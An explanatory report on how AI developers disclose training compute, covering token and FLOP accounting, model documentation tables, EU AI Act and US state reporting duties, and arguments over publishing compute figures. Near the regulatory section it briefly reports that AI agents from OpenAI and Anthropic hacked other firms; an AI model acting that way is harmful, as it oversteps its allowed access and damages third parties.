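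Token counts from different developers may not represent the same amount of text either. On general Korean text, Solar Open 2's tokenizer averages 5.40 bytes per token and the Chinese model Qwen3.5's averages 4.36. Text that comes to a trillion tokens with Solar's tokenizer would therefore come to about 1.24 trillion with Qwen's. The developer's own count is still correct for calculating compute, but comparing amounts of text also requires byte counts. Ettinger and colleagues give both for their web data, 36.5 trillion bytes and 8.1 trillion tokens.

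A complete disclosure also gives the share of training data that is synthetic, the model that generated it and the amount of generated text the developer discarded. Readers need these details to estimate the computation used to generate the data. For Pebble, generating the data took more computation than pretraining, counting the discarded tokens.

### Why data is more sensitive than size

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to be vague about their training data, but not about the number of parameters or layers in a model, which can't provide evidence for such a case. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that this litigation has encouraged secrecy about how companies create datasets and what the datasets contain. Authors and publishers can use a list of sources to find out whether they have a claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion,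 about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A developer can disclose the total number of tokens it used to train a model, such as 15 trillion, without identifying a single book, so copyright is a poor reason to withhold that number. A breakdown by source is riskier, especially if it lists books separately. Apart from copyright, developers may still regard the total as a trade secret.

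A developer can describe its data sources while revealing little about them, as OpenAI did in its statement under California's law on training data. Orr reports that the statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether the data includes their work.

### Three documents side by side

The table compares documentation for an open-weight model, a fully open one and a closed one. The K3 entries come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3* (2026), except for the training stages, which come from the technical report. The third column covers the training section of Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which describes two versions of one model with different safeguards.

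| Item | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Olmo 3 32B (fully open) | Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mixture-of-experts, 16 of 896 experts per token plus 2 shared | Dense transformer | Not given |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion total, 104 billion active | 32 billion | Not given |
| Layers and width | 93 layers, width 7,168 | In an appendix | Not given |
| Attention | Linear in 69 layers, full in 24 | 4,096-token window in three of every four layers, otherwise full | Not given |
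| Context length | Up to 1,048,576 tokens, in four stages | 8,192 tokens, extended to about 65,000 in the last stage | Not given |
| Vocabulary | 160,000 tokens | Names the tokenizer, which is public | Not given |
| Number format | 4-bit weights from fine-tuning onward | 16-bit throughout base training | Not given |
| Stages after pretraining | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation from nine teachers | Midtraining, long-context training, then fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Post-training and fine-tuning, without details |
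| Training tokens | Not on the card | 5.5 trillion, plus 300 billion in later stages of base training | Not given |
| Data | Not on the card | Released, with sources and amounts | Broad categories and a cutoff date of June 2026 |
| Hardware and time | Not on the card | Up to 1,024 H100s, about 47 days for base training | Not given |

Ettinger and colleagues give enough information to check the compute. The formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU-hours. The run took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. The difference is plausible because the reported time includes restarts after crashes and other periods when the team couldn't run at full speed. The reported utilisation of 41% is therefore too high for the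 whole run, which averaged about 33%.

A reader can use K3's model card to calculate the training compute per token but not the total, because the card doesn't give the number of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 was trained on the same number, its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵. If it was trained on twice as many, its pretraining took nearly twice the threshold. Without the number of tokens, even a very detailed description of the architecture can't show whether K3 crossed the threshold.

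Anthropic's section on training takes up less than a page of a document of more than 200 pages. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. But Anthropic does name its web crawler, explain that the crawler follows websites' instructions on what it may collect, and state that some of the training data is synthetic. Moonshot's card for its open-weight model has none of this information, so Anthropic's document is more informative about data collection even though its model is closed.

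Olmo 3 shows that full disclosure is practical, though for a much smaller model than K3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model that combines attention with linear recurrent layers, but it has only 7 billion parameters.

### Inferring attention from response times

Outsiders can learn something about a closed model's architecture by timing its responses. In *Long-context latency scales quadratically for GPT-5.6 …* (September 2026), Epoch AI's Jason Li measured how long four models took to begin answering prompts of increasing length. A model must process the whole prompt before it produces its first token. If full attention accounts for much of that work, each additional prompt token should add more time than the one before.

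OpenAI charges double for input when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. This gave Li a reason to expect a difference between the companies' models, but prices don't necessarily follow costs, so Li tested the models directly.

Li sent 262 requests with prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, taken from Project Gutenberg's public-domain books. Each prompt asked for the single word "OK", with reasoning switched off, so that writing the answer would take almost no time. Providers often save the results of processing a prompt and reuse them for repeated text, which would have spoiled the measurements. To prevent this, Li put a new 16-digit number near the start of every prompt, which forced the model to process everything after it again. Li sent the requests one at a time, with short and long prompts in random order, so that busy periods would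 not affect only one length.

Li then fitted a curve to each model's times:

time = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens, α is a fixed delay, and β is the part of the time that grows in proportion to length. The key number is γ, which measures how much the curve bends upward. If γ is zero, the relationship is a straight line.

| Model | Requests | Estimate of γ | 95% interval for γ |
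|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

(The intervals come from a slightly different fit.) By these curves, doubling a prompt from 425,000 to 850,000 tokens raises Terra's time from 4.5 to 11.2 seconds, a factor of 2.5, and Sonnet's from 6.0 to 11.5 seconds, a factor of 1.9. The two models are almost equally fast at 850,000 tokens, so a single measurement at that length would not have shown that Terra's time grows faster.

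Li concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic made very different architectural choices, and that full attention contributes much less to the processing of long prompts in Claude than in GPT. The evidence for Sonnet is good, and Li got similar curves with two other methods, which attribute some of the time to delays from queues and busy servers. The evidence for Opus is much weaker, because its interval includes both zero and Terra's estimate of 8.0.

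Sonnet's nearly straight line could come from linear attention, sliding windows or sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones, so it doesn't identify the design. Terra's curve also doesn't show that OpenAI uses full attention in every layer, because a model with full attention in only a quarter of its layers would still have a quadratic term, though a smaller one.

Response times also depend on how the company runs the model. For instance, a provider could flatten the curve without changing the architecture by assigning more chips to longer prompts. In Li's later measurements, the estimate of γ fell from 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol to 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was slower with short prompts but faster with the longest ones. OpenAI may have changed the model's attention or the system that serves it, and the times alone don't show which.

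The method provides no information about the number of parameters or training tokens, so it can't replace a disclosure of training compute. Its conclusions about attention would be stronger if Li had also timed an open-weight model such as K3, whose arrangement of attention layers is public. That would show how much curvature a known design produces in practice.

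## Reporting to regulators: what the law requires

A developer that never publishes its training compute may still have to report it to a regulator. In the European Union, developers of large models must record their training compute and give it to the authorities on request. California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, but don't require those developers to publish it.

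A second hypothetical model, Boulder, shows how much the rules differ. A large company trained it in 2026 and sells access to it in the EU and the United States. Boulder has 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 250 billion are active. The company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, using 16,000 H100s for 55 days. The training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 250,000 times Pebble's total and the same as Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-2. Any other computation that counts under EU rules is too small to change the figure.

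### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act regulates companies, including foreign ones, that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since that is hard to measure, the Commission's 2025 guidelines add an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had first proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft. GPT-3's training compute was three times the final threshold, and Boulder's is 300 times.

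The second threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, but only with arguments about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the presumption stands, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

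The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to *Article 52*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the Act. Boulder's run passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 days. But a company that has reserved 16,000 chips for 55 days knows before training starts that it will pass that threshold, so the notification was probably due around the beginning of training, months before any release.

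The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement, which for Boulder means evidence of its compute. The developer can attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in another annex. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public may therefore learn that Boulder is on the list without learning how much compute was used to train it.

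### What developers have to document

Annex XI of the Act lists what every developer of a general-purpose model must record for the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the text, the list includes:

- the architecture and number of parameters
- the number of data points used for training, testing and validation, and where they came from
- the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations
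- the training time
- the known or estimated energy consumption, which the developer may derive from the computational resources.

A separate list, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, covers what the developer must give companies that build products on the model. It includes the architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data, but has no entry for compute, training time or energy.

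Annex XI doesn't specify how precise the figures should be. That detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Code's transparency chapter, provide a Model Documentation Form with a separate column for each kind of recipient. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets the most detail, followed by national authorities and then the companies that build on the model. Boulder's entries would look like this, with energy estimated at Olmo 3's 1.31 kWh per GPU-hour:

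| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Key design specifications | About 100 words | Same | Nothing |
| Total parameters | 1.2 × 10¹² | Over 1 trillion | Over 1 trillion |
| Amount of training data | 2.0 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 6 × 10¹ days, 9 × 10⁵ H100-days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
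| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | 2.8 × 10⁴ MWh | Same | Nothing |
| Computation needed to use the model | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per 100,000 tokens | Same | Nothing |

The developer must also tell both kinds of authority how it measured or estimated the compute and the energy. If it lacks critical information from a cloud provider, it can enter "N/A" for energy, but it must state what kind of information is missing.

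With these entries, the AI Office can check the compute figure against the hardware. At the chip's dense 16-bit peak, 9 × 10⁵ H100-days would give 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Boulder's total implies a plausible utilisation of 39%. National authorities can't do this check because they see only a range for the training time and an order of magnitude for the compute. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same compute entry as Boulder.

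Checking the figure against the model is harder, because the Form has no field for active parameters and nothing else on it prompts developers to state them. Using the total parameter count in the formula 6ND gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Boulder, almost five times too high. Developers of mixture-of-experts models should state the active count in the design description or the explanation of their method.

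The Form also has no fields for the number of chips, their owner, carbon emissions, water use or cost. An official can work out the average number of chips by dividing the H100-days by the number of days. For Boulder, the rounded entries give 15,000 chips instead of the actual 16,000.

Companies that build on the model get less detail than Annex XII seems to require. The annex refers to the "number of parameters", but the Form shows these companies only which of eight ranges the number falls in, the highest being over a trillion. A company that needs more detail to integrate the model or comply with the Act can ask for it, and developers that have signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days.

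### Who sees the documentation

Developers send companies that build on the model the entries of the completed Form meant for them. The other entries go to the AI Office only if the Office requests them, on its own initiative or on behalf of a national authority. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. A developer whose model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train might therefore never have to send its compute figure to anyone, but Boulder's developer must send its figure because its notification must contain the evidence.

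Officials who receive the information must keep it confidential. Article 78 specifically protects trade secrets, and Oliver and Bommasani note that recipients must also have adequate cybersecurity. The Act requires only one document about training to be public, a summary of the content used to train the model. The summary's template covers data size only in broad ranges, so it doesn't help readers calculate compute.

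The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, which is a weak incentive. Wan and colleagues found that signatories score slightly higher than other companies on transparency, but the difference is mostly in information such as usage policies.

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers from writing the documentation for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still publish the summary of training content and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so Boulder's developer would have to document its compute even if it released the weights.

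This makes the 10²⁵ threshold especially important for open-weight models. Kimi K3 could be on either side of it, depending on how many tokens Moonshot trained it on. Assuming the model's licence qualifies, Moonshot would have no duty to document its compute below the threshold but would have the full set of duties above it.

### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the original provisions on compute documentation still apply. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no changes to the articles on thresholds, notification and documentation, or to the annexes that list the required information. The regulation's delays apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which the Act regulates separately.

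The Commission has not yet settled how to measure compute and energy, though Article 53 lets it adopt binding rules on the method to make the documentation comparable and verifiable. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that by February 2026 the Commission had moved the method for estimating energy consumption down its list of priorities. Until such rules exist, developers choose a method and describe it on the Form.

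There is no technical standard to follow either. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission hasn't yet asked the standards bodies for one on general-purpose models. Only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Signing the Code doesn't create that presumption, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

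The documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, companies that put a model on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok-2, released in 2024, has this later deadline, while Boulder had to comply from the start.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But the Commission may not be able to check many developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

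Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026 because their AI agents hacked other firms. These are the first prominent cases, and they don't concern compute documentation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The documentation duties are clearer, because the Act explicitly names the number of floating-point operations.

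### The revoked American order

For a little over a year, the United States also had a federal reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report their training activities, the results of safety tests, who held the weights, and how they protected the models against theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

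The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit peak. Boulder's developer would have had nothing to report, because its model took less than a third of the compute threshold and its 16,000 chips were less than a sixth of a reportable cluster.

The information went to the government rather than the public. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed turning the order into a quarterly reporting requirement, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. State law still uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

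### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Its most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that have trained or started to train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers | Applies to Boulder? |
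|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Almost certainly not |

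California's SB 53 uses training compute to define which models it covers, but doesn't require developers to publish the figure. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to include the architecture, number of parameters, hardware or energy use. If a developer published only what the law requires, readers could tell that training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not how much more.

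Large developers in California also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law doesn't require these summaries to include a compute figure either.

SB 53 and the EU rules also count compute differently. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Its definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which often counts under the Commission's rules. The same model could therefore have a much higher total under the EU rules, so a developer close to either threshold needs to calculate both totals.

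The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's and replaced the spending test with a threshold of more than $500 million in revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for these developers.

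Illinois's main addition is an annual audit of large frontier developers, the first that any state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may well need to see compute records, but that wouldn't make the records public.

If Boulder is the largest model its developer has trained, these laws do not cover the company, even if it earns billions of dollars. If the company has also trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it is a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework, but California requires it to publish a report only for the larger model. In the EU, the company would have to document both models and notify the Commission about both.

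### Whether compute is a good criterion

Compute thresholds have attracted criticism since the first ones appeared. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate as methods improve. For example, DeepSeek's V3 is well below the EU threshold, but on many tests it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used much more compute. The law presumes systemic risk only for Meta's model.

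If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that required 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would require about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026.

Hooker's other main point is that a trained model can often solve harder problems if it generates a long chain of reasoning before answering, which doesn't add to its training compute. Two models with the same training compute may therefore have very different capabilities in use, depending on how much computation the developer allows for each answer. The EU's Form has a field for the computation needed to use a model, but its purpose is to estimate energy consumption, and it doesn't count towards the threshold.

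Compute budgets are also growing, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly based on its own estimates, and couldn't rule out another 22. Bertuzzi (April 2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028.

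These trends support opposite changes to the threshold. If too many ordinary models exceed it, the Commission should raise it, but if highly capable models need less and less compute, a higher threshold would miss more of them. Critics who call the threshold outdated may therefore disagree about how to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The technology industry group CCIA also wants it raised, according to Euronews (2025). Hooker instead suggests thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

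Defenders reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to find models that deserve closer examination, not to decide what safety measures they need. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it against the chips used. Capability tests may be a better guide to risk, but no one can run them until there is a model to test.

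That is a good defence of the EU's design, because a developer can argue that its model is less risky than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a risky model below the threshold. The defence is less convincing for the state laws, under which a developer with no model above 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties, however capable its models are. SB 53 does at least require California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

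Even in the EU, the compute threshold works as a filter only if the Commission corrects the threshold's mistakes. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a threshold review among the year's priorities. By April, however, the Commission hadn't committed to an update. It had also given lower priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models. Those rules would help most with capable models trained using little compute.

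Changing the threshold would affect disclosure less than the dispute suggests. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, Boulder's developer would no longer have to notify the Commission or meet the extra safety duties. But as long as the model stayed closed, the company would still have to document its compute for the AI Office, because that duty starts at 10²³ FLOP.

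## Deciding what to make public: the arguments for and against

The developer of Boulder, the hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has to give that figure to the EU's AI Office but doesn't have to publish it. There is a strong case for publishing it, rounded to one significant figure. The case for also publishing the parameter count, the amount of data and the architecture is weaker, because competitors can learn much more from the combination.

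### Separating more compute from better methods

AI models improve because developers use more compute and find better ways to design and train them. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) call these better methods "know-how" in their Our World in Data article, *AI leaders say they want transparency*. They argue that nobody can judge how fast AI might advance without knowing how much of the progress comes from compute and how much from know-how.

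Compute has physical limits. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, local grids sometimes can't supply enough electricity, and new factories and power plants can take years to build. Governments can also restrict access to chips, and communities can oppose data centres. Know-how doesn't face the same bottlenecks. If it accounts for most progress in AI, models could keep improving very quickly and leave governments little time to react. Bachler compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when people could work only so many extra hours but better machines could keep raising output.

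A small calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the compute figure. Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and released a successor a year later. Outsiders conclude from test results that matching the successor with the old methods would take 100 times the first model's compute. The company hasn't published the successor's compute, and the best outside estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

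| Successor's true compute | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Compute's share of the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 times | 30 times | 26% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 times | 10 times | 50% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 times | 3.3 times | 74% |

In each row, the two gains multiply to 100, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. If the company couldn't get any more chips but its methods kept improving at the same rate, the next year's gain could be anywhere from 3.3 to 30 times. A government therefore can't tell from this estimate whether a chip shortage would slow AI down.

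A factor of three is optimistic, since Bachler reports that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. With an error that large, the calculation couldn't rule out that the company's methods had got worse. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a shorter version of the argument, Ritchie (2026) adds that researchers have no estimate for half of the models, including almost every leading model of the past year.

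A published figure wouldn't settle the question by itself, since the 100-fold improvement is also an estimate. Know-how also depends on compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli models progress in methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. A chip shortage would therefore slow the growth of know-how as well, so Bachler overstates the contrast between compute and know-how. To measure this effect, outsiders would need figures for R&D compute as well as for final training runs.

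### Other uses for the figures

Disclosing training compute helps readers compare models fairly, because a better test score may reflect better methods or just more compute. Readers know that DeepSeek's V3 needed far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B only because both developers published enough to calculate it. They can't make the same comparison for the leading closed models.

Disclosing a planned model's training compute and hardware helps electricity planners forecast how much power it will need, so they can start on the grid connection early. Boulder's 16,000 chips drew about 21 megawatts on average, including overhead. A successor with ten times the compute, trained on the same type of chip in the same time, would need about 210 megawatts. A planner couldn't estimate this from knowing only that a bigger model was coming.

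**Cost and market concentration.** Boulder's final run took about 21 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $63 million at $3 an hour. A competition authority could use that figure as the minimum a new company would have to spend to train a similar model. The full cost is much harder to estimate from outside. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that it spent $10 million in total, including $4 million on processing data and only $2 million on the final pretraining run. An outsider who estimated only the cost of that run would miss four-fifths of the total.

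**Environmental accounting.** In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google states that its data centres and offices consumed about 24 billion litres of water in 2023, 14% more than in 2022. Google gives no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that the index scored. If Google disclosed the model's training compute, outsiders could at least roughly estimate the energy and water used to train it.

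**Holding companies to their commitments.** Bachler quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in September 2026 that the company wants to "be extremely transparent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Both companies have also reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. To check this, outsiders would need regular figures for the compute used in reinforcement learning. A single total for each new model would arrive too late and wouldn't separate reinforcement learning from the other stages of training.

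### The reasons developers give

In its response to the index, Google said that it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but doesn't publish the result. It was concerned that "specific numbers of FLOPs, along with parameters, could give competitors an idea" of its proprietary approach when combined with the architecture and training data summary that the index also covers. It added that the combined figures could help "bad actors" work out further details, and that reverse engineering could expose security vulnerabilities. Google concluded that these risks outweigh the benefit.

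As a further reason for not disclosing total compute, including experiments, Google said that compute may be "an increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks because models are becoming more efficient. It called the cost of building the model highly confidential because competitors could learn about its research investments and product plans. For energy, it said that precise and consistent measurements aren't yet technically feasible and that no standard method exists. It gave no reason for withholding the training time or the amount of data.

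According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic called its training compute "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It used the same sentence for training time, hardware, energy, emissions, water and compute allocation. Wan and colleagues found that sentence in 27 of Anthropic's 100 answers.

There is some logic to treating water use as intellectual property, because a competitor could work backwards from water to energy, from energy to GPU-hours and from GPU-hours to training compute, though each step would add uncertainty. A company that wants to keep its compute secret therefore has a reason to withhold the other figures too. This doesn't explain why the compute itself needs protection, and Anthropic gives no reason in its sentence.

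In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of one week's R&D compute that went to safety research, although it had called compute allocation proprietary a year earlier. It hasn't published the full breakdown by team specified in the index, but some of the information evidently wasn't too sensitive to release.

Google's argument about energy is weak. In August 2025 it published its own method for estimating the environmental impact of using its models, despite the lack of an industry standard. The index also accepts estimates and requires only one significant figure.

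### What a competitor could learn

Google's main argument is about a combination of figures, so it matters which figures a developer publishes together. The formula 6ND shows what a competitor could work out about Boulder from each combination.

| What Boulder's developer publishes | What a competitor can work out |
|---|---|
| Compute: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The approximate computing budget |
| Compute and active parameters | Also the training tokens, about 17 to 23 trillion |
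| Compute, active parameters and tokens | Also whether a large share of the compute went to something other than pretraining |
| All of these, the architecture and the sources of data | Much of the basic recipe |

Total training compute alone reveals little about a model's design. The same total could come from 250 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, 500 billion on 10 trillion, or 100 billion on 50 trillion. A competitor with a good estimate of the parameter count, perhaps from the model's speed and price, could narrow down the possibilities, but its result would be no more accurate than that estimate.

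Adding the number of active parameters matters because the competitor can then calculate how many tokens the developer used per parameter, which is about 80 for Boulder. Developers run experiments to find a good ratio, so knowing it could save a competitor some of that work. Once the developer has published both parameters and tokens, the compute figure adds little unless it is much higher than 6ND. That gap might show that the developer had invested heavily in reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

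Google is therefore right that the combination is more sensitive than any one number, but this is a poor reason to withhold total compute alone. The index scores each item separately, so Google could publish its compute and still withhold the model's size. It has already disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts transformer trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each. A competitor probably learns at least as much from that as from a compute figure such as "5 × 10²⁵ FLOP", the example in the index's instructions.

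Even a rounded total can help a competitor. Suppose another company needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model as good as Boulder. From Boulder's figure, it would learn that someone had found methods about ten times as efficient. It wouldn't know what the methods were, but it would know they were worth looking for. This drawback is hard to avoid because the public would use the same comparison to judge how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from know-how. Bachler's claim that there is "no good reason" to withhold the figure is therefore too strong, at least for a company with a large lead in efficiency.

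Bachler wants publication to be compulsory. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of publishing, because each developer would learn about its competitors while revealing something about itself. The most efficient developer would still lose the most, and a national law might not apply to foreign competitors.

IBM and Writer published their training compute, but this doesn't prove that publication is harmless for the largest developers. Each spent about $10 million or less on its model, so companies with far larger budgets would probably learn little from their totals. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers may see their investment in compute as a core competitive advantage, which would make secrecy a deliberate strategy.

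The security argument is less convincing than the commercial one. Google explains that attackers who knew the sources of its training data could plant harmful text in them. It gives no comparable explanation for compute, and it is hard to see how knowing a rounded compute total would help someone attack a model. Google and Anthropic both disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft, which seems more useful to an attacker than a compute total.

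### Whether the figures would mislead

Some critics doubt that compute figures would mean much even if companies published them. Kevin Lacker, a reader who commented on Ritchie's article, objected that the figures wouldn't be consistent because companies count FLOP in different ways. He added that a FLOP on an A100 isn't worth the same as one on Nvidia's newer NVL72 system.

He is right about the counting. Pebble's total grew about a hundredfold when it included every computation that someone might reasonably count. But this is a reason to state what a figure covers, which takes one sentence. The Frontier Model Forum also has a common counting method, which Google endorses. If the leading developers all used it, the remaining differences would be far smaller than the errors in outside estimates.

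The objection about chips rests on confusing the amount of computation with its speed and energy use. A newer chip performs more operations per second and probably uses less energy for each, but a model that needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations needs the same number on either chip. Differences between chips make GPU-hours hard to compare, which is a good reason to publish FLOP as well. Newer chips can also use less precise number formats, which complicates this slightly, but the Forum counts every operation equally.

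A more fundamental objection is that people should care about what a model can do, not what went into it. Google made a similar point when it called compute a flawed proxy. Capability tests are the better guide to what a particular model can do now. If regulators use compute to decide which models are dangerous, as in the dispute over legal thresholds, its weakness as a proxy is a serious problem.

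Ritchie replies that inputs help people understand where AI is heading and how quickly, even though compute is not a substitute for capability. In the example of the two models, the test results alone showed a 100-fold improvement but not whether it would continue without more chips. If compute predicted capability perfectly, publishing it would add little, because anyone could work it out from the test results. The growing efficiency that Google cites makes compute harder to work out this way, so publishing it is more useful.

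### Rounding, ranges and delay

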